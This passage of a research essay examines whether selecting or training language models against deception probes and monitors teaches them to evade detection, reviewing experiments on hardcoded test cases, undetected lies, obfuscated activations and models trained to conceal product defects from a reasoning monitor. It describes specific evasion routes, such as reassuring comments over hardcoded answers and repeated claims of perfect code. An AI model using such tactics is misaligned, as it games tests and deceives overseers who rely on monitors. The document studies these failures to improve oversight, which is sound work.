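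Their simplest result comes from counting. Suppose that, for any recipe fixed in advance, the company's sample of problems has probability β of giving a seriously misleading score. If the earlier rounds could have turned out in K ways, they could have led the company to at most K recipes, so the probability that the sample gives a seriously misleading score for the recipe it reached is at most K × β. Over several rounds the numbers of outcomes multiply, so the bits, which are their base-2 logarithms, add.

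With a budget of 50 training runs, one-shot selection has 50 possible outcomes, or 5.6 bits. Splitting the same budget into five rounds of ten, with each winner determining the next set of recipes, gives 10⁵ possible histories, or 16.6 bits. If β is one in a million, the upper bound on the chance of being misled is 0.005% for one-shot selection and 10% for the five rounds. Developers who look at the full ranking of ten recipes, instead of just the winner, can extract up to 21.8 bits per round.

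These are worst-case bounds, and the typical damage may be much smaller. But a safety case depends on rare failures, so knowing the average damage isn't enough. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that limiting the average information an analysis reveals about the data controls overfitting only in expectation, not with high probability.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout that restricts what the analyst learns. It compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout data. If the two are close, the analyst receives only a one-bit confirmation. If they differ, the analyst receives a value with carefully chosen noise added. The number of questions the analyst can answer with the holdout set then grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

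For the coding company, such a procedure would keep the score on a few hundred problems close to the score the detector would give on an unlimited supply of problems. It addresses the 30% of variance that is noise, but not the 20% that comes from traits that fool the detector, so a model that fools the detector on every problem would still consistently receive a very clean score.

### Starting again from the winner

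The pressure grows faster if each round resumes training from the last winner's weights, because real traits then carry over. Suppose the company trains ten variants per round, and each round produces as much new variation as the original pool, in the same proportions. Each round then adds 0.77 standard deviations of good behaviour and 0.31 of fooling traits. After ten rounds the totals are 7.7 and 3.1, compared with 1.25 and 0.50 for one-shot selection from 100 runs. The noise doesn't accumulate, because the company measures again in every round.

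Good behaviour can improve only until the model never hardcodes. Once the variants stop differing in how much they hardcode, the remaining variance comes from fooling traits and noise, and fooling traits rise by 0.44 per round instead of 0.31. This could happen well before hardcoding reaches zero if the recipes the company is willing to try no longer affect how much the model hardcodes.

Accumulating changes over several rounds also avoids the limit on one-shot selection. Suppose complete concealment requires ten small changes, each of which appears independently in one run out of ten. A single run has a one in ten billion chance of containing all ten, so picking the best of 100 runs would produce such a model at most once in 100 million attempts. But if each change survives further training and makes the score a little cleaner, by enough to be distinguished from noise, a round of ten variants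 has about a 65% chance of including the next change. The company would have all ten after about 15 rounds, even if they had to appear in a fixed order.

### Training without a gradient

Keeping only the winner wastes most of what the scores reveal. Evolution strategies, a family of search methods from the 1970s, use the other scores as well. The program makes N copies of a model and adds different random noise, ε, to the weights of each. It scores every copy and standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Writing Z for the standardised score and α for the step size, it then updates the original weights:

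change in weights = α × average of (Z × ε)

The update adds the noise from copies that scored well and subtracts the noise from copies that scored badly. When the noise is small, a copy's score changes roughly in proportion to how far its noise moves it along the gradient. Averaging over many copies cancels the noise in other directions, leaving an estimate of the gradient without anyone having to differentiate the detector.

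The update uses the score, so this counts as direct training, but it is closely related to repeated selection. As Gupta describes, classical evolution strategies select the best few copies and set the parent model's weights to the average of theirs. If the program keeps just one copy, it is doing repeated selection from the last winner's weights. A company that averages the weights of its five cleanest checkpoints is somewhere in between.

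This can work on a large language model even though the estimated direction barely aligns with the true gradient. With 30 copies of a model with seven billion weights, the cosine between the two is only about √(30/7,000,000,000), or less than one ten-thousandth. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned entire language models with a population of 30. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a Qwen model with three billion weights improved from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of the paper's reinforcement learning runs reached 32.5%.

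*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes the size of that advantage. On two smaller models, evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but did not beat it. The models also lost earlier abilities, which *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes to overfitting and considers avoidable. Even so, a few dozen scores per step were enough to train the models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a version that needs less compute because it uses simpler noise, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested an improvement to it on models with up to 14 billion weights.

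The score can also be awkward to differentiate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies because its score depended on how a model's direct answer related to a separate answer about its own knowledge. An audit that checks a model's answers against each other could be used as a training signal in the same way.

Such a small number of scores may be enough because the model already has the behaviour and needs only a small push. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapted models by learning one constant vector per layer, or about 40,000 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Average accuracy over 17 tasks was 0.746, against 0.745 for a standard method with over 200 times as many trainable numbers. When they fine-tuned models the standard way and kept only the part of the change that was the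 same for every input, that part preserved 92% of the gain on rules the models could already follow, and 74% on arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which the models had to learn from scratch. By analogy, selection might easily bring out an evasive habit that a model already has, such as writing reassuring comments, but have more trouble finding a trick that exploits an arbitrary quirk of one probe.

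In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) used one-shot selection followed by a vote. They added random noise to a language model thousands of times, scored each copy once and had the 50 best copies vote on new questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, a three-billion-parameter model reached 86.7%. Solving problems that the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3 percentage points of the gain. Another 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had answered correctly, but in a format that the checker rejected. More than half of the improvement therefore came from changes in format, and a detector's score could improve for equally superficial reasons.

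The vote was important to this result, since the single best copy did substantially worse than the 50 together. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reports matching or exceeding the results on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights, by adding random biases to the model's outputs before selecting and voting. That weakens the evidence that better models are common among a model's near neighbours, and a developer who releases a single model would need them to be common.

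Qiu and colleagues also give a reason to expect less evasion from evolution strategies than from reinforcement learning. When they rewarded models for brevity, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They attribute this to evolution strategies optimising the average score of many perturbed models, which is harder to exploit than the score of one. Averaging would give little reward to an evasion that works only at one precise setting of the weights, but it would not reduce the reward for a robust evasion, such as a misleading comment above a hardcoded answer.

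## What happens when models are trained directly against detectors?

In some experiments, training directly against a detector produced models that lie in nine out of ten answers while staying below the detector's threshold, and in others it produced models that an independent grader found more honest than before. Researchers have to compare a selection experiment with both kinds of result, and with a control in which probes stopped working although nobody had trained or selected against them.

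### Four ways a run can end

The control comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues. They used a coding task called MBPP-Honeypot, based on a collection of short Python problems, in which a model can earn reward by hardcoding test cases. Their setting is therefore close to the coding company's. They trained models by reinforcement learning and subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward. In outline, training tried to raise

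reward for passing tests − λ × probe score − β × divergence from the starting model

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a suspicious score. The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between the output distributions of the trained model and the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the two models close.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. To tell them apart, an experimenter runs the trained model's text through both the original and trained models and applies the same probe to each model's activations.

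| Outcome | Does the model hardcode? | Probe on the original model's activations | Probe on the trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Clean | Clean |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Alarm | Clean |

The penalty increased the incentive for obfuscated policies, which typically include a justification for the hardcoding, because a hardcoded solution that the probe doesn't flag keeps its full reward. Obfuscated activations appeared with or without a penalty, and Taufeeque and colleagues attribute them to representation drift. When both the penalty and the KL term were strong enough, training could produce honest models. A strong penalty removes the advantage of hardcoding that the probe detects, and a strong KL term discourages the model from moving far from its starting point to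 produce text that the probe misses.

### Probes that fail without any pressure

In the control, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the probe penalty and trained on the coding task as usual. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the gap between deceptive and honest text shrank from 3.3 standard deviations to between 0.6 and −0.4. A negative gap means that deceptive text scored as less deceptive than honest text. A new probe for the task still scored 1.00, so the trained model's activations still distinguished hardcoding perfectly, but the direction measured by the old probes no longer tracked it.

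Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a probe fail. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, rewarding it for one verdict without checking whether that verdict was correct. On puzzles with short proofs, a linear probe fitted before training could still detect the truth after the model had collapsed into bluffing. This probe had a narrower task than a general deception probe, which may be why it kept working.

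This kind of drift could easily be mistaken for evasion caused by selection. Suppose the coding company trains with ordinary reinforcement learning and compares an early checkpoint with a late one. The figures are illustrative, but the two AUROC values are in the range that Taufeeque and colleagues found.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are hardcoded | 10% | 60% |
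| AUROC of the probe | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Hardcoded solutions that the probe catches | 95% | 10% |
| Honest solutions that the probe flags | 5% | 5% |
| All solutions flagged | 14% | 8% |
| All solutions hardcoded and not flagged | 0.5% | 54% |

The company chooses the late checkpoint because the probe flags fewer of its solutions. That checkpoint would have had exactly the same weights if nobody had run the probe, so selection did not make the probe fail. It did cause the release of a bad model, which is serious. An experimenter who compares only the starting point and the selected checkpoint will see the miss rate rise from 5% to 90%, and may wrongly conclude that selection taught the model to evade.

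Repeated selection makes it easier to mistake drift for an effect of selection. Each round adds more training and more drift, so the miss rate can rise from round to round even if the company chooses checkpoints at random. The commenter on Sharkey's post would expect the same rise from optimisation against the detector. Only a comparison with checkpoints chosen at random after the same amount of training would show whether selecting on the detector's scores contributed to it.

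### Why the reward sends no gradient through the probe

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue theoretically, using only the product rule, that a penalty in the reward should produce obfuscated policies but not obfuscated activations.

Write π(y) for the probability that the model writes solution y, and R(y) for the reward that y earns, including the probe penalty. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible solutions. When the weights change slightly, both factors can change:

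gradient of expected reward = sum of R(y) × gradient of π(y) + sum of π(y) × gradient of R(y)

The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so both sums become averages over solutions that the model actually writes:

gradient of expected reward = average of [R(y) × gradient of log π(y)] + average of [gradient of R(y)]

The first average says to make well-rewarded solutions more likely. The second says to change the reward that a given solution earns. For the test results it is zero, because a fixed piece of code passes or fails regardless of the weights. For the probe penalty it isn't, since the probe reads activations and these depend on the weights. By the chain rule, the second average equals

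−λ × average of [change in probe score per change in activations × change in activations per change in weights]

Policy-gradient methods, which include the usual kinds of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first average, because the training software treats the probe's score as a plain number attached to a solution. A developer who puts the probe in the loss and differentiates through it is using the second average, which gives the direction in which to change the activations to fool the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes earlier work, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models shifted their representations when developers optimised against a probe in this way.

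The omission matters when a change to the weights alters a model's internal state but not its output. Suppose someone multiplies every matrix that writes to the internal state by the same matrix, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of that matrix. The two cancel, so the output is unchanged, but the directions the probe was trained to detect have moved. No solution becomes more or less likely, so the gradient of log π(y) is zero along this change, and the first average does not move the weights along it. The second average would move them along it immediately if that lowered the probe's score.

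GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a company samples 16 solutions, gives each a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and subtracts 1 if the probe flags it. Five solutions are real and pass, nine are wrong and fail, and two pass by hardcoding. The probe flags the one that is plainly hardcoded and misses the one with a reassuring comment. The group's average reward is 6/16, or 0.375. The flagged solution scores 0.375 below average, and the one the probe missed scores 0.625 above it, the same as the real solutions. If the problem is so hard that no real solution appears, training reinforces only the hardcoding with the reassuring comment.

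### Can the pressure reach activations anyway?

In September 2026 a critic objected that the derivation is falsely reassuring. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise objectives that have no usable gradient, the critic argued, so the lack of a gradient through the probe cannot offer much protection. If the model happens to produce misbehaviour that the probe misses, training will reinforce it. The critic argued that even a probe that missed a lie in just one of every 10,000 outputs would miss too many. The critic also suspected that Taufeeque and colleagues saw good results because they trained only briefly.

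In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps on 256 responses each, or 102,400 responses in all, so an evasion with a one-in-10,000 chance would turn up about ten times. How common it then becomes depends heavily on the KL term. If training runs until nothing improves, the best attainable policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward ÷ β), up to a common factor, where β is the weight on the KL term. If a hidden lie earns 1 more than an honest answer, its probability relative to that answer is therefore multiplied by e^(1/β).

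| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of hidden lies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Almost 100% |

Real runs stop before they reach this limit, and reward units differ between experiments, but the table shows that a modest change in β can make an adequate probe useless.

The reply to the critic was that these objections don't address the actual claim. The claim is that a penalty in the reward encourages the model to write text that doesn't trigger the probe, but doesn't encourage cleaner-looking activations for a given text. Both sides therefore agree that reward pressure can lead to undetected misbehaviour, but disagree about the form it takes. The critic answered that the activations are as much a part of the policy as the text, because they produce each token and then respond to it. The pair of cancelling matrices is a good counterexample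 to the strong version of that point, because it changes the activations without changing the policy. It is less useful in practice, because most changes to a model's weights affect both its text and its activations.

The best evidence on training against detectors comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A probe read the trained model's activations, and its score entered the reward as a penalty. To separate evasion through changed text from evasion through changed representations, they also ran the probe on the original model's activations for the same text. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first began to cheat in ways that the probe would have missed even in the original model's activations. After cheating had become dominant, the probe also scored the trained model's activations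 lower than the original model's on the same text. They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to evade through its representations, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues found.

The drop might be ordinary drift, which the control in *The Obfuscation Atlas* shows can be large. Two comparisons make that less likely. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, some runs still learned to cheat, but the activations didn't drift. This isn't a perfect control, because dropping responses also changes what the model trains on. Drift was also greater where the monitor accounted for more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (−0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation).

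These results are consistent with the derivation, which rules out direct pressure on the activations but not indirect pressure. Reinforcing clean-looking text may also strengthen the internal states that lead to it, and these states may then spread to cheating of every kind, which would fit the order of events. Examining only the last checkpoint would have revealed both kinds of evasion, but not that one came before the other.

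### When the misses are common enough to learn from

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector always read the original model's activations, so a given answer received the same score however much the trained model had changed. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by changing the text of its answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were lies, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

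The results depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Models trained with GRPO against a detector that caught 95% of lies went on to lie in 8% of their answers, while those trained against one that caught 57% lied in 93%. The change came at a true positive rate of around 70 to 75%.

That threshold is surprisingly high. With Cundy and Gleave's reward values of 1 for the truth, −1 for a caught lie and 2 for a missed one, a model that lied without regard to the detector would receive an average reward of 2 − 3 × (true positive rate). This exceeds the reward for the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. Models that lied against a detector with a 57% catch rate must therefore have been favouring the lies it misses. Cundy and Gleave's explanation of the honest runs also suggests this. With a good enough detector, missed lies were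 so rare in the data that the reward model, which learns from the labels and then scores the training outputs, didn't learn to reward them. With a more powerful reward model, deception generally increased at a given catch rate. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the catch rate that developers need.

The training method mattered almost as much. DPO, a form of preference learning that trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic catch rates. GRPO scores new answers that the model writes during training, so the model can search for lies the detector misses. DPO uses only one pair per question, which gives the model little chance to learn which lies get through, and the model seemed mainly to learn how often the labels favoured lies overall. One-shot selection gives the model no feedback from the detector, although a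 developer who runs many rounds of selection can do some of the searching for it.

The KL term made much more difference when the detector caught about 70% of lies than when it caught about 90%. With the 70% detector, the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed. At the lowest β, the model answered every question with a fixed template that opened with a show of caution and gave an approximate initial report.

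Nearly all answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. An operator could still have caught those with a lower threshold, but would have had more false alarms.

### When honesty pays better

The most encouraging case is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates whether each is false. The model can then keep, retract or correct a suspect claim, and a second pair of probes scores its attempt. Only the second pair's score is used in the reward. It is multiplied by language-model ratings of whether the attempt is legible and on topic, so gibberish that a probe scores highly earns little reward.

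After 360 training steps, the whole system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from placing corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which reduced errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The change in the model itself accounted for the other 10. Prasad and colleagues checked for obvious ways the trained model could have lowered its hallucination count without becoming more accurate. It made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't become vague, and a language model used as a judge preferred its answers to the original's 50.9% of the time.

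The reward probes also kept working. During training they read the frozen starting model's activations, so the model being trained could gain nothing by obfuscating its own. Prasad and colleagues then ran the same probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose among attempts. The rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially unchanged. This test used one training run. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged success, so mistakes shared by the probes and the grader could go unnoticed, though the team checked a sample of the labels by hand.

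Their explanation is that the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probe, and they accept that further optimisation might change this. The rewards probably matter too. Cundy and Gleave rewarded a missed lie twice as much as the truth, whereas this scheme gave no extra reward for making things up. A model trained under it would have reason to evade the probe only if that were easier than honestly retracting a claim, and a retraction such as "I'm not certain about that date" is easy to write.

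Bottman and Oblomkov quantified the same sort of comparison in an experiment without a misalignment detector. Their models could bluff for a guaranteed reward b, or try to prove the honest answer and receive r if the proof was valid. If a proof succeeds with probability p, training should favor honesty when p × r is greater than b. No run that started above this threshold collapsed. For a model whose proofs succeeded 77% of the time, reaching the threshold required a reward for a valid proof at least 1.3 times the reward for a bluff. Some runs that started just below the threshold also survived, because training improved the model's proofs before bluffing crowded them out. But when the reward for honest answers was too high, models that checked programs began to call about half of the correct ones buggy.

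Wong and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed the difficulty of their programming problems. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard set, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. A model that can often solve the problems can earn reward without cheating. Problem difficulty therefore matters for any comparison between selection and direct training, because the same detector could look robust on easy problems and ineffective on hard ones.

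### Random errors and exploitable ones

*Steering RL Training*, the earlier post that introduced the programming task, reported more favourable results for probes. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 steps without a monitor, it cheated in about 79%. With a probe penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs, although the probe was only 80% accurate. A penalty based on the true labels, with random errors added to reduce its accuracy to 90%, did worse. The model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

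In the later experiments by Wong and colleagues, models learned to cheat in most runs with a probe penalty. Artificial monitors with random errors and an accuracy of only 70% or 90% matched or beat probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. This may be because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a model can learn that a judge accepts explanations. In training against the judge, the share of cheating responses with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. Random errors can still do harm under selection, where a lucky score can decide which checkpoint the company keeps, so detectors may rank differently under selection than under direct training.

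The two sets of results differ partly because of the probes' training data. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was trained on examples of the same cheat it was meant to detect, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other datasets. Wong and colleagues also ran twice as many steps and did ten runs per condition instead of three. When they fitted a probe to cheating responses from three unmonitored runs and then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no model learned to cheat and the activations didn't drift. On seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the same probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for those models had become lower than their text warranted, although the models still mostly behaved well. If they started cheating later, the probe would be less likely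 to detect it.

Small or infrequent penalties were too weak to stop the cheating or make the model hide it, so these runs ended in blatant deception. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but led to more drift. In the most extreme setting, the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and carried twice the weight of a correct answer. In 40% of these runs, the model gave only wrong answers and earned its reward by drifting away from the probe.

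Of the direct training methods in these experiments, dropping flagged responses is the closest to selection. With probes, it prevented drift but not cheating, because the model could still learn from the responses that the probe missed. *Steering RL Training* describes how cheating can then escalate. As the monitor removes more than half of the responses, the few undetected cheats make up a growing share of the rest, and they get most of the reinforcement because correct answers are rare. Cheating broke out in one of three runs with the probe and two of three with a judge.

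A company that discards whole models could face a milder version of the same problem, since undetected cheats again survive. This version involves far fewer selection steps: the monitor has 102,400 chances to influence the weights in a run of 102,400 responses, but only one chance to influence the company's choice from a pool of 20 checkpoints. The probe results are consistent with exclusion favouring an obfuscated policy over obfuscated activations, but they come from one small model and one kind of cheat.

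Better design also helped on other tasks, but unevenly. Wong and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems and dropped flagged responses. With these changes, a probe reduced how often a medical chatbot agreed with patients' wrong guesses by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The same changes reduced made-up facts in biographies by only 9 points. The biography probe had caught 68% of fabrications in its own training data, but about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to fabricate. Wong and colleagues also found that a model trained against one judge became harder for other judges to catch, which weakens any check that relies on a held-out detector.

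### Direct pressure and a choice among checkpoints

One recent experiment trained models directly against a detector, then selected among the finished models. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) wanted a model with deceptive reasoning to test a method for repairing it. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short Python problems, rewarding them for passing visible tests and for getting past a monitor that reads the chain of thought. They kept the final checkpoint that had cheated most in its last training outputs.

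On 192 new problems, with four attempts at each, 86.3% of the chosen model's solutions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The monitor flagged 9 of these 663 cheats (1.4%) and 3 of the other 105 solutions (2.9%), so it was, if anything, slightly more likely to flag a solution that wasn't a cheat.

The evasion here is nearly complete, but the model was the most extreme of three, so the result can't serve as an estimate of what direct training does on average. It also doesn't measure selection by detector score, because Anwar and colleagues chose the model by its true rate of cheating, without consulting the monitor. That choice may still have favoured evasion. Training had penalised all three models for cheating that the monitor caught, so the one that still cheated most was likely to be one whose cheating the monitor seldom caught. A company that trains against a monitor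 and then picks the checkpoint with the highest test score could select for evasion in the same way, without looking at any detector scores.

Choosing one model out of three is weak selection. The choice conveys at most 1.6 bits, and if the models' cheating rates were normally distributed, the highest of three would average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The size of the effect depends on how much the three runs differed. In the programming experiments above, runs that differed only in their random seed often ended at opposite extremes. With that much variation, even choosing among three could turn a mixed result into a dramatic one. To separate the effect of selection from that of training, an experimenter would need the cheating rate and the monitor's catch rate for all three models.

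Anwar and colleagues repaired the chosen model by training it further, with a reward for reasoning that makes its final code more predictable and a limit on how far the code for a given piece of reasoning could change. Neither the monitor nor the hidden tests entered the reward, but they used both to choose how tight to make the limit, comparing the monitor's catch rate and false alarms in training under several limits. Cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats. They then gave the repaired models' reasoning to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it followed its own reasoning. The unrepaired model could therefore still write honest code, and most of what had gone wrong was in the reasoning it had learned to produce.

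They also repaired a model that had learned to hide its reasoning without any monitor in its reward. Following an earlier experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and then on documents about a monitor that reads its reasoning and the threat of shutdown if caught. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. In tests on defective products, the model denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. A candidate pool can therefore contain evasive models because of their training documents, before anyone trains or selects against a detector.

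## Which existing experiments come closest to testing selection alone?

No published experiment appears to have selected whole language models by a detector's score and then measured the misbehaviour that the detector missed. A search for studies that chose among models, checkpoints, hyperparameters or data mixtures in this way found nothing closer than a simulation without language models. One search can easily miss a study, and companies may have unpublished results. Researchers have tested related questions by training against one detector while monitoring others, picking single answers by a proxy score, and searching for training methods by benchmark score.

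### A simulated population

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats a model as a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another, the ground truth, for how good its effects really are. A deceptive belief looks good on the test but does harm. In each generation, models with better test scores leave more copies, and the ground truth has no influence on which models survive.

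If the two numbers follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

If looking good is uncorrelated with true value, 25% of beliefs look good but are harmful. Selection raised this share to about 35% on average over 50 runs. It could have reached 50%, because half of the beliefs that look good are harmful in that case. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it settled, because the models could only inherit existing beliefs. When Eicher also let beliefs mutate, the average test score under strong selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96, while stronger selection went with slightly lower true value. The result without mutation resembles selection from a fixed pool, and the result with mutation resembles repeated selection, although the fall in true value was small.

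In a later version of the simulation, harmful and benign beliefs came in clusters with the same average test score, so the test could not distinguish the clusters. This design ensured that deceptive beliefs did well. The simulation shows what happens when a test can't detect deception, but not how often real training produces models whose deception a real detector can't detect.

### Training against one detector and watching the rest

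In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, published measurements of what happens to detectors that are not used in training. The team trained Qwen3-8B on the hardcoding task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus λ times a detector's suspicion score between 0 and 1. Many runs used λ = 1, but in others the team set λ to 0.5 or raised it gradually from zero to get more hardcoding to study. Models that stayed honest solved only about 60% of the problems, so hardcoding earned more reward if the detector missed it.

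The experiment used six detectors. Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, was the weak monitor (AUROC 0.90 on example solutions), and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one (0.99). Each monitor had two versions, one that read only the model's output and one that also read its chain of thought. The other two were a general deception probe and a probe fitted to human-written examples of honest and hardcoded solutions. In each run, one detector supplied the penalty and the others only monitored, except in the control runs, where none supplied a penalty. Both probes read the original model's activations, so representation drift could not affect their scores.

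The models rarely evaded the strong monitor. When they did, they often only lowered its suspicion of a hardcoded solution from 1.0 to 0.9. They learned to evade the weak monitor, and this evasion carried over well to the other version of the same monitor but much less to the probes. The team estimated that training that lowered the weak output monitor's average suspicion of hardcoded solutions from 0.90 to 0.80 would lower the general probe's average suspicion from 0.80 to about 0.79.

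The results for d′, which measures how well a detector separates hardcoded from honest solutions, were less orderly. In the control runs, most detectors got slightly worse, probably because the models' outputs changed as they hardcoded more. After the team subtracted this decline, training against the strong monitor seemed to improve most of the other detectors. Training against a probe made all four monitors considerably worse, perhaps by more than it worsened the other probe. The error bars were wide, and the team has little confidence in that last comparison. All the evidence comes from a few dozen runs of one model on one task. The averages include only runs in which hardcoding passed 10% at some point, so they describe what happens to detectors once a model hardcodes, not how often it starts.

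One run shows how a held-out detector can fail. During training against the weak chain-of-thought monitor, the model began to repeat, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. The weak monitor's suspicion of hardcoded solutions fell to zero. The strong chain-of-thought monitor had no influence on the reward, but its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. It still rated hardcoded solutions as suspicious, but it now rated honest ones as suspicious too, because the model praised its honest code in the same way.

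The following estimates assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of honest solutions before training, and a change in the honest scores only. The strong monitor would still catch 98% of the hardcoded solutions, but it would also flag 80% of the honest ones. If the operator raised the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5%, the monitor would catch only 35% of the hardcoded solutions.

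More often, the suspicion scores of different detectors fell together, while their d′ values moved together less closely. The team infers that training is more likely to evade a held-out detector than to degrade it. If the detector is evaded rather than degraded, a new threshold restores much of its usefulness.

The detectors that got worse did so gradually during training, so checking the held-out detectors a few times during a run would give a developer a better chance of noticing the decline and stopping the run. But the team warns that such checks can easily become hill-climbing on the held-out detectors. A developer who stops a run after a bad result, changes something and keeps the run with the best detector results is doing repeated selection. Aether did not test this, since its detectors either entered the reward or had no effect on the run. The study shows that a detector can fail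 even when it supplies no training signal, and an experiment on selection would have to account for this.

### Choosing among answers

Best-of-n sampling selects among a model's answers rather than among models, but researchers can also train the model on the same score and directly compare selection with training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made that comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters served as the ground truth. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and watched the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these formulas to the change in gold score:

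best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were four times β, the peak would come at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a pool of about 150 answers. With a larger pool, the proxy score would keep rising while the answers got worse.

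The distance d grows slowly under best-of-n. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 60,000, about the most used in the experiments, raises d only from 1.9 to 3.2. A company that picks one of 20 checkpoints reaches a d of at most 1.4. Reinforcement learning moved the models much further from their starting point.

Selection's apparent safety advantage is less clear when the two methods are compared at equal proxy scores, which is closer to what the coding company would need to know. At first, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score for a given proxy score, but it then reached a higher peak than best-of-n. In this experiment, selection was weaker than training but not better in every respect at the same proxy score.

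In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) later scored answers with several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of the scores. This practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. These results fit MacDermott's expectation that several decent detectors can work as well as one very good one, at least under selection. However, none of these experiments involved hidden misbehaviour; the gold model scored the general quality of answers.

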